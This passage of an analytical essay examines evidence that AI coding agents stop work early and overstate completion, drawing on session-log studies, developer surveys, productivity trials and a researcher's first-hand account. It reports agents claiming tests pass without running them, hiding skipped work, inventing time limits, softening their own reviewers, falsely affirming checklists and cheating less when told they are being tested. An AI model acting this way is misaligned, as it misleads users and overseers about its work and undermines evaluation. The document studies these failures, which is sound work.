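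Many of the other claims involved real work that the agent had not checked well enough. One agent tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with a simulated version of its host program, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. An agent that had learned to stop early might skip a realistic test, but so might one that wrongly thought its quick test was enough. The 37.2% therefore measures inaccurate reporting, and the rate of early stopping could be much lower.

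Agents' final messages also leave out most of their actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with the agents' tool calls in the 5,851 sessions of an early SWE-chat release. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

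This figure shows how little of a run someone sees if they read only the last message. It is weak evidence about honesty, because users don't want a report that lists every file the agent opened. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so a true statement such as "I updated all twelve callers" would cover only one of the twelve edits.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were true, but their method proved unreliable when they checked it. A language model judged 67% of a sample of 99 claims to be supported by the log, but a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%. The researchers drew no conclusion about the overall rate. Like the judges that Advani tested, a grader this lenient would reward many unsupported reports. In one case, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests.

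Another of their findings suggests how a false report might arise. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the work. For example, an agent that planned to update twelve callers and stopped after eight might report updating all twelve. However, the comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so a resemblance to the plan doesn't prove that a report was false.

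The largest study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second public source. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Inaccurate self-reporting, such as announcing success too early, occurred in 22.6% of them, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions. Agents broke an explicit instruction more often, in 38.3% of episodes.

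Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less honest, because other faults may have declined faster. Part of the rise may also come from a shift towards agents that run in a terminal, where inaccurate reports account for 26.7% of objections, compared with 20.4% in code editors. Within each group, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

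Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Under this rival explanation, weak graders could lead agents to claim they are finished too early even if users are not impatient. Their data can't test this, because they could not identify a cause from the logs for nearly half of the inaccurate reports.

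### Why the rates are so far apart

The four studies count different things:

| Study | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% in SWE-chat, 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that concern inaccurate reports | 22.6% |
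| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the final report mentions | 9.4% |

The rates of 1.8% and 37.2% both describe SWE-chat, so differences in users or tasks are unlikely to explain much of the twentyfold gap. Most of it probably comes from different definitions. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful if it gives the wrong number of to-do items, but Transluce would call that error severe only if it had serious consequences.

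Task difficulty matters more in comparisons between real use and controlled tests. Agents misled the user in about 55% of OverclaimBench runs, where each job involved at least 100 files. An agent asked to explain a function or fix one line has much less work to skip.

The figures from Tang and colleagues also depend on what developers notice, so they would fall if developers checked less carefully. The breakdown by type in Yang and colleagues has a similar bias, because it includes a claim only if a user challenged it and the agent admitted the problem. Their sample of 435 reports avoids this bias because the researchers checked the reports themselves.

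That sample is the best evidence here that inaccurate reports are common in ordinary use. Transluce's much lower rate is a better estimate of how often blatant or damaging cases occur.

### How long users let agents run

Impatience can matter only if agents keep people waiting. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the median turn (the agent's work on one user message) lasted about 20 seconds. Nine in ten turns took less than a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

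The earlier model of ratings shows what these times imply. In its base case, a minute of waiting costs one point and a noticed gap costs 100. If an agent halves the length of its run by skipping work, these are the detection rates below which it gains:

| Full run | Time saved by stopping halfway | Early stop wins if users notice fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.2% of gaps |
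| 90 seconds | 45 seconds | 0.75% of gaps |
| 55 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 27.5% of gaps |

A gap in a 20-second job probably matters less than a gap in an hour's work. But even if a noticed gap lost the agent only 5 points, the agent would gain by stopping halfway through the 20-second run only if users noticed fewer than about 3% of gaps. On these assumptions, user impatience gives agents a substantial reason to stop early only in the rare long runs. Those runs may still account for much of the time people spend waiting, and they may become more common as developers delegate larger tasks.

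Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Some may have grown tired of waiting, while others may have seen the agent heading in the wrong direction, and the counts don't separate the two. Far more often, users let the agent finish and then objected, with about 46% of prompts correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Users therefore seem to object more to the results than to the wait, although the log wouldn't show whether someone tired of waiting had switched to another window.

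Agents stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. If the programmer's request left it unclear whether the refunds code was included, the agent would usually guess. Answering a question would have taken her some time but might have prevented the gap.

### Faster work and its later costs

If speed comes at the expense of completeness, the resulting problems may appear after the session ends. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

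In the trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, and the developer would have remembered it as about 80. Developers spent 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing or cleaning up its output, which would be about 5 and 11 of the 119 minutes. Even with no waiting, the task would have taken longer with AI than without it.

The trial did not measure false completion claims, and its tools, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date. But it still shows that even experienced users can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A company that relied on users' impressions would have wrongly concluded that these tools saved time.

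*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI this time (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). For 47 new participants, the estimate was 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

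Some participants in that experiment found it hard to record their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A small analysis by METR (2026) of transcripts from seven of its own staff suggests that running several agents at once may add to the time saved. Users who do other work or run other agents while they wait have less reason to be impatient with a long run, as the model of ratings suggested.

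Newer models have since made people faster. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants tried to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot measured how fast the program ran, so an agent could not improve this result by exaggerating.

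Studies of whole projects follow the code for longer. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), development sped up considerably at first, but the gain faded, while two signs of poor quality rose and stayed high. Warnings from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score of how hard code is to follow, rose by 41%.

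*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared projects that adopted agents able to submit their own changes with comparable projects over time. Work sped up substantially only where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39% whether or not the project had visibly used AI tools before.

Neither result shows that agents cut corners to save time. According to *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, much of the increase in warnings came from the code growing faster, and a project without AI that grew at the same pace might have accumulated just as many. These measures also detect unfinished work poorly. In some programming languages, each of the four callers left unchanged would trigger a warning. In others, none would, and the code would even be simpler than if they had been updated.

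Rework during code review is more relevant to the question. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews then took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The companies' software output rose less than their coding productivity.

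This suggests that companies catch some of the problems, but that a second person often finds them. If the programmer accepts the agent's report and a colleague finds the four missing callers the next day, the colleague's comment appears in the review system, but the company that trains the agent may see only that the programmer kept the edits. It would then record a success for work that her employer had to send back. However, Chen and Stratton's results don't show how many of the revisions concerned missing work, and some may have concerned style or design.

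### When users find out

Users who discover a false claim lose time and often become annoyed. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. These averages are well above the medians reported earlier because some cases took much longer, with a tenth taking more than 32 minutes. The times exclude the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so users could have lost more time than the figures show.

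Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of the false report, because someone whose program still crashes would be unhappy even if the agent had admitted that it couldn't fix the problem.

In the same data, 139 of the 188 messages in which a user first challenged a claim (74%) expressed dissatisfaction. A measure that counts annoyed follow-ups, as Cursor's does, would miss about a quarter of these challenges if it classified messages the same way. With that miss rate, users in the rating model's base case would have to notice 27% of gaps, rather than 20%, before stopping early lost its advantage.

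Logs can't directly show when a user fails to notice a problem, but comparing two of the studies gives a very rough estimate of how often users object. Yang and colleagues examined at most one report per session and found an unfaithful one in 162 of the 500 sessions they sampled, or 32%. Tang and colleagues found about 18 objections to inaccurate reports per 100 sessions, so at most about 18% of sessions contained one. If the two samples were comparable, users openly objected in no more than about 55% of the sessions with an unfaithful report.

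The true share could be much lower, because some sessions contain several objections and may include unfaithful reports that the researchers did not sample. Users may also notice a problem and fix it themselves without complaining. The comparison therefore can't show whether detection is above or below the 20% threshold, but it suggests that complaints would seriously undercount inaccurate reports, even among developers who correct their agents as closely as those in SWE-chat.

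In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer committed. These developers kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% in sessions where both contributed. Their commits also introduced more security weaknesses, 0.47 per 1,000 added lines compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions. Weaker checking by these developers could explain both differences, but so could the kinds of projects that people hand over entirely. These developers objected to the agent's work about as often as the others did, so they were not accepting everything.

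*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models 4,799 questions about the state of 37 benchmark coding tasks. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 92.7% for one that read the full record. Even when the agents' fixes had passed hidden tests, the gap was 34.8 percentage points. The readers were models, so people might do better or worse, and most of the missing details may not have been signs of unfinished work.

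The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The programmer might therefore learn about the four missing callers by asking, "Which callers did you leave unchanged?" Asking takes far less time than reading the transcript, but it works only if the agent knows it missed those callers. She also has to think of the question, even though the report gives her no reason to.

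Another model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare reports with the agents' records and flag unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those the researchers had identified. With detailed guidance on what to check, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In the base case, showing users the model's warnings before they rated the work would be enough to stop rewarding false claims, with or without the guidance. Neither version could reliably catch callers that the agent never found, because the agent's record would not mention them. Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained against such a detector might learn to evade it.

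## What developers say about speed and unfinished work

Logs record how developers respond to an agent's work, but not how much they mind the wait or what they would give up for a quicker result. Product reviews and surveys offer some evidence on both. This evidence mainly concerns the first two steps of the argument, that users dislike waiting and that they often can't tell finished work from unfinished. It can't show what a company rewarded in training, so it doesn't rule out any of the rival explanations.

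### Reviews of coding assistants

Programmers who use the code editor Visual Studio Code can add AI assistants from an online store and review them there. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *My productivity is boosted, but*, studied reviews of 32 popular assistants. They collected 5,908 reviews, dropped those with fewer than ten words, and drew a random sample of 361 from the rest. Two researchers noted every quality that each review mentioned and whether the reviewer liked or disliked it. These are some of the results:

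| Quality | Mentions | Praised | Criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of suggestions | 43 | 39 | 4 or fewer |
| Helpfulness of suggestions | 32 | 14 | 17 |
| Response time | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Completeness or redundancy | 11 | 3 or fewer | 8 |
| Use of memory and processor | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Speed came up in only about 5% of the reviews, and most of those reviewers were happy with it. Reviewers mentioned accuracy two and a half times as often. Complaints about incomplete or redundant output outnumbered complaints about slowness, but they covered both too little output and too much. One reviewer objected that the assistant predicted a single character, and another that over 90% of its output was repetitive.

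The counts are too small for precise comparisons: with three complaints among 17 mentions, the true share of complaints about speed could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. The assistants are also a poor match for today's agents. The list came from the store in November 2024, when most of the 32 assistants completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. People who were content to wait a few seconds for a suggestion might still resent waiting half an hour.

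Junior developers were more positive about the assistant than experienced ones. Among the reviewers, 14 of the 15 junior developers called it helpful, while two of the five experienced developers saw little value in it. Junior developers may benefit more from the help, but they may also notice fewer faults, as expected from the second link.

### "Almost right" answers and trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 66% of respondents said they encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-written code took more time, according to ADTmag (2026). An "almost right" solution could be unfinished, such as one that updates only eight of a function's twelve callers, or it could be complete but have a subtle bug, so the 66% doesn't measure unfinished work. It also leaves out people who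 never noticed a problem.

Only 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools that year. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* puts the previous year's figure at 43%. Trust then appeared to rise sharply. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31%.

Most of that rise probably comes from a change in the answer options. In 2026, 48% of respondents chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and another 16% trusted AI for low-risk tasks only. Many of these respondents might have counted as distrustful in 2025. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. General attitudes barely changed, with 60% favourable in 2025 and 62% in 2026.

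Developers who rely on AI only where they can check its output should catch many gaps, but checking may be harder than the survey answer implies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Code review was the most serious bottleneck for 45%, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think they need more of it. Still, the results suggest that even people who can read code can have trouble spotting gaps.

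In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders spent more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, so some faults may reach a second person, as they did in the companies whose code reviews took longer after they adopted agents. But these are impressions, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The drop may also reflect higher expectations or a different mix of respondents.

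### What people say and what they choose

Developers kept adopting tools they said they distrusted. The share using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In 2026, 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents did so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents may not be typical developers.

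Developers may use agents heavily despite distrusting them because they put up with faults to save time, or because they give agents work they can check. When developing with AI, 67% of respondents generated code in areas they knew, while only 20% used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

A more basic problem is that none of these questions makes people choose between speed and completeness. Someone who values accuracy in a survey might still vote for the first agent to finish in Cognition's arena. A better question would offer a choice between an agent that updates all twelve callers in 30 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes but has a 10% chance of missing four of them. If each minute of waiting takes off one point and a gap takes off 100, as in the rating model's base case, the quick agent is the sensible choice because it saves 20 points of waiting and loses 10 on average.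 Preferring speed would then be no mistake, as long as users knew the real risk of a gap, which false completion claims hide.

### A detailed account from one user

Surveys count complaints but don't show what the agents did. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in April 2026, provides much of that detail. It draws mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and concerns the fifth link, that agents stop early and overstate what they did.

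On large tasks with loosely worded instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone but said it had finished. Its reports often listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and either omitted the gaps or played them down. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when it was difficult to check whether they were complete. When one user asked it to reproduce a published experiment and try variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

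In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work during slow operations and users could interrupt it. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way for users to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When told to remove the old versions, it again did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest.

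When Greenblatt asked the agent directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it usually said at once that it had not. Xu, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that agents could answer most questions their reports left open. Greenblatt takes his agent's answer as a sign that it might have known, at some level, that the work was unfinished. But an agent would give the same answer if it compared its work with the instructions only when asked.

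### Time limits that did not exist

Greenblatt also reports that when a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the working agent sometimes replied that it had "time constraints", although it had none. When he set a budget, agents used it as a reason to stop early. He tentatively advises users not to imply that the agent should finish quickly, and to set budgets higher than they otherwise would.

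These observations are close to an experiment that the controlled tests did not include, in which half the prompts would ask the agent to hurry. If he is right, an impatient user can make an agent stop early just by asking for speed, even if impatience played no part in its training. But he did not run the same tasks with and without a budget. The agent also invented time limits when nobody had set any, so it may have used the stated limit as an excuse when something else made it stop.

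### Making the agent finish

Greenblatt tried several remedies:

| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Written instructions to work thoroughly and resist stopping early | The agent often ignored them |
| A checklist to complete before stopping | It helped somewhat, but the agent skipped steps |
| A second agent to review the work | It helped further, but the first agent made excuses that sometimes persuaded it |
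| A stop hook that required a statement that the checklist was complete | The agent followed the checklist better, but sometimes made the statement falsely |
| A planning agent that split up the job and reassigned missing parts | It helped agents stay focused and complete their tasks |

The final combination mostly controlled the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated. In the worst cases, measures aimed at a specific fault resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of a related one. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent time on unproductive steps. Without one, the agent still skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist followed by separate checks.

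The extra time matters most to impatient users. Suppose checks add ten minutes and prevent 80% of gaps, and a user loses one point per minute of waiting and 100 points per gap. The checks are worthwhile if more than 12.5% of tasks would otherwise have gaps, or more than 20% if the checks prevent only half of them. For a user who dislikes waiting twice as much, gaps would have to be twice as common to justify the same checks. A user who believes the agent's reports may not see a reason to run any checks.

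Reviewing agents have weaknesses of their own. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder criticism. Runs in which the agent cheated could also get good reviews, because they looked better despite accomplishing less. Reviewers did best when told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. A company that has agents review their own code could therefore make users wait longer without catching many of the gaps.

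### Guesses about the cause

Greenblatt mainly suspects that work that is hard to check was graded poorly in training, which may have rewarded agents for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning that they had. He also suggests that agents learned to finish early because of a length penalty, or because some training harnesses couldn't summarise a long transcript and cut off runs that outgrew the context window. He presents all of these as guesses.

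The timing partly fits the last guess. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 could take in a million tokens, five times as many, and tended to stop early after about 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt thinks much of the improvement came from the larger context. But an agent that stops with several hundred thousand tokens left hasn't run out of space, although it could have kept a habit learned under tighter limits.

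None of these causes requires an impatient user, although a company may adopt a length penalty with impatient users in mind, as Cursor did.

Many of his tasks were also very difficult, hard to check and unlike ordinary software work, and he often ran agents for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer problems when a developer works closely with an agent on typical coding tasks. Some people told him that Codex oversold its work less. He acknowledges that in many cases he couldn't tell whether the agent was being misleading or lacked the ability.

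### What companies have reason to fix

Unfinished work makes agents less useful to customers and to the AI companies' own researchers. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to make fairly quick progress on the faults that are easiest to notice and measure. Consistent with this, Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher default effort after complaints. Greenblatt doubts that commercial pressure will be enough where the work is hard to judge.

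The argument depends on how companies solve the problem. If they collect better training data for commercially important tasks with easily verified results, or concentrate on goals with clear numerical measures, agents might finish ordinary coding jobs but still produce superficial work on open-ended research. A training method that generalised well from easily checked tasks to others would help with both.

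For the twelve callers, this predicts that companies will fix the gaps that quickly cause errors. If the refunds code fails only in rare cases, the programmer and the company may both fail to connect the failure with the agent's report. The reputation mechanism has the same limit, because customers can't leave over a gap they never discover.

However, companies can more easily measure unfinished work that agents don't report by comparing the agents' reports with transcripts, as OverclaimBench did. Whether they do this depends partly on whether they trust their existing measurements. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less trustworthy than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own metrics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a lab employee who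 sometimes describes current AIs as "pretty aligned" objected to the post's omissions, but not to its particular claims.

### The forecasts so far

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using agents. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future agents as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that agents would no longer stop without good reason than that they would report honestly, and he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work that experts struggle to judge.

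The forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In September, Parrott and Shipper (2026) reported in *Vibe Check* that Claude Fable 5.1 ran for days at a time on coding challenges. That suggests progress in getting agents not to stop too early, though a long run can still end with a false claim that the work is finished. The report also doesn't show how the model behaves on tasks at the limit of its abilities.

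There is less sign of progress on honest reporting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative study from November, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that gives agents opportunities to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in runs that at first looked like grading errors, Fable 5.2 had misreported which numbers its code used, and peralice concluded that it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5.

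The lower cheating rate may also overstate the improvement in ordinary use. In one test, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. If the newer model behaves better when a task looks like a test, companies could mistake good test results for a general change in behaviour.

OverclaimBench is closer to the tasks in the forecast, because its jobs are long and tedious. In its tests, models released after April, including Opus 5, still made many false claims that their reviews were complete. The jobs were designed to expose the problem, but the results still make it unlikely that the behaviour will have almost disappeared by April 2027. A large reduction in early stopping remains plausible, but one in overselling looks doubtful.

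### Users who accept a slower agent

Some experienced users choose slow models for difficult work, which suggests that impatience does not dominate their judgment. Parrott and Shipper called the first Fable the most powerful coding model they had tested, even though it was "slow and hard to understand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the latest version for difficult, complex or long tasks, but finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. If other users choose the same way, they are most willing to wait for large jobs, where skipped work is likely to matter most.

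These reviewers like speed too. Parrott and Shipper praised Fable 5.1 for being fast as well as more powerful, and Mowshowitz called the price of fast mode "a remarkably good deal". They seem willing to wait for better work and to pay to get the same work sooner. Both reviews come from enthusiasts. A slow model isn't necessarily thorough, and none of the reviewers measured whether the slower model left fewer gaps in its work.

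A complaint about Opus 5 gives a clearer example of someone who would accept interruptions to get the right result. In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, Mun logadan (2026) considers Opus 5 more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but prefers the older models, which stop to ask when a request is unclear and don't change plans without permission. Answering questions takes time, so an impatient user would prefer the model that guesses.

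Mun logadan suspects that benchmarks are to blame, but labels the idea "Baseless speculation". A good benchmark task contains everything the agent needs, so an agent scores better by making a bold assumption than by asking a question. In the example of the twelve callers, an agent trained on such tasks might assume that the refunds code was outside the request, update the other eight callers, and report that all the callers were done.
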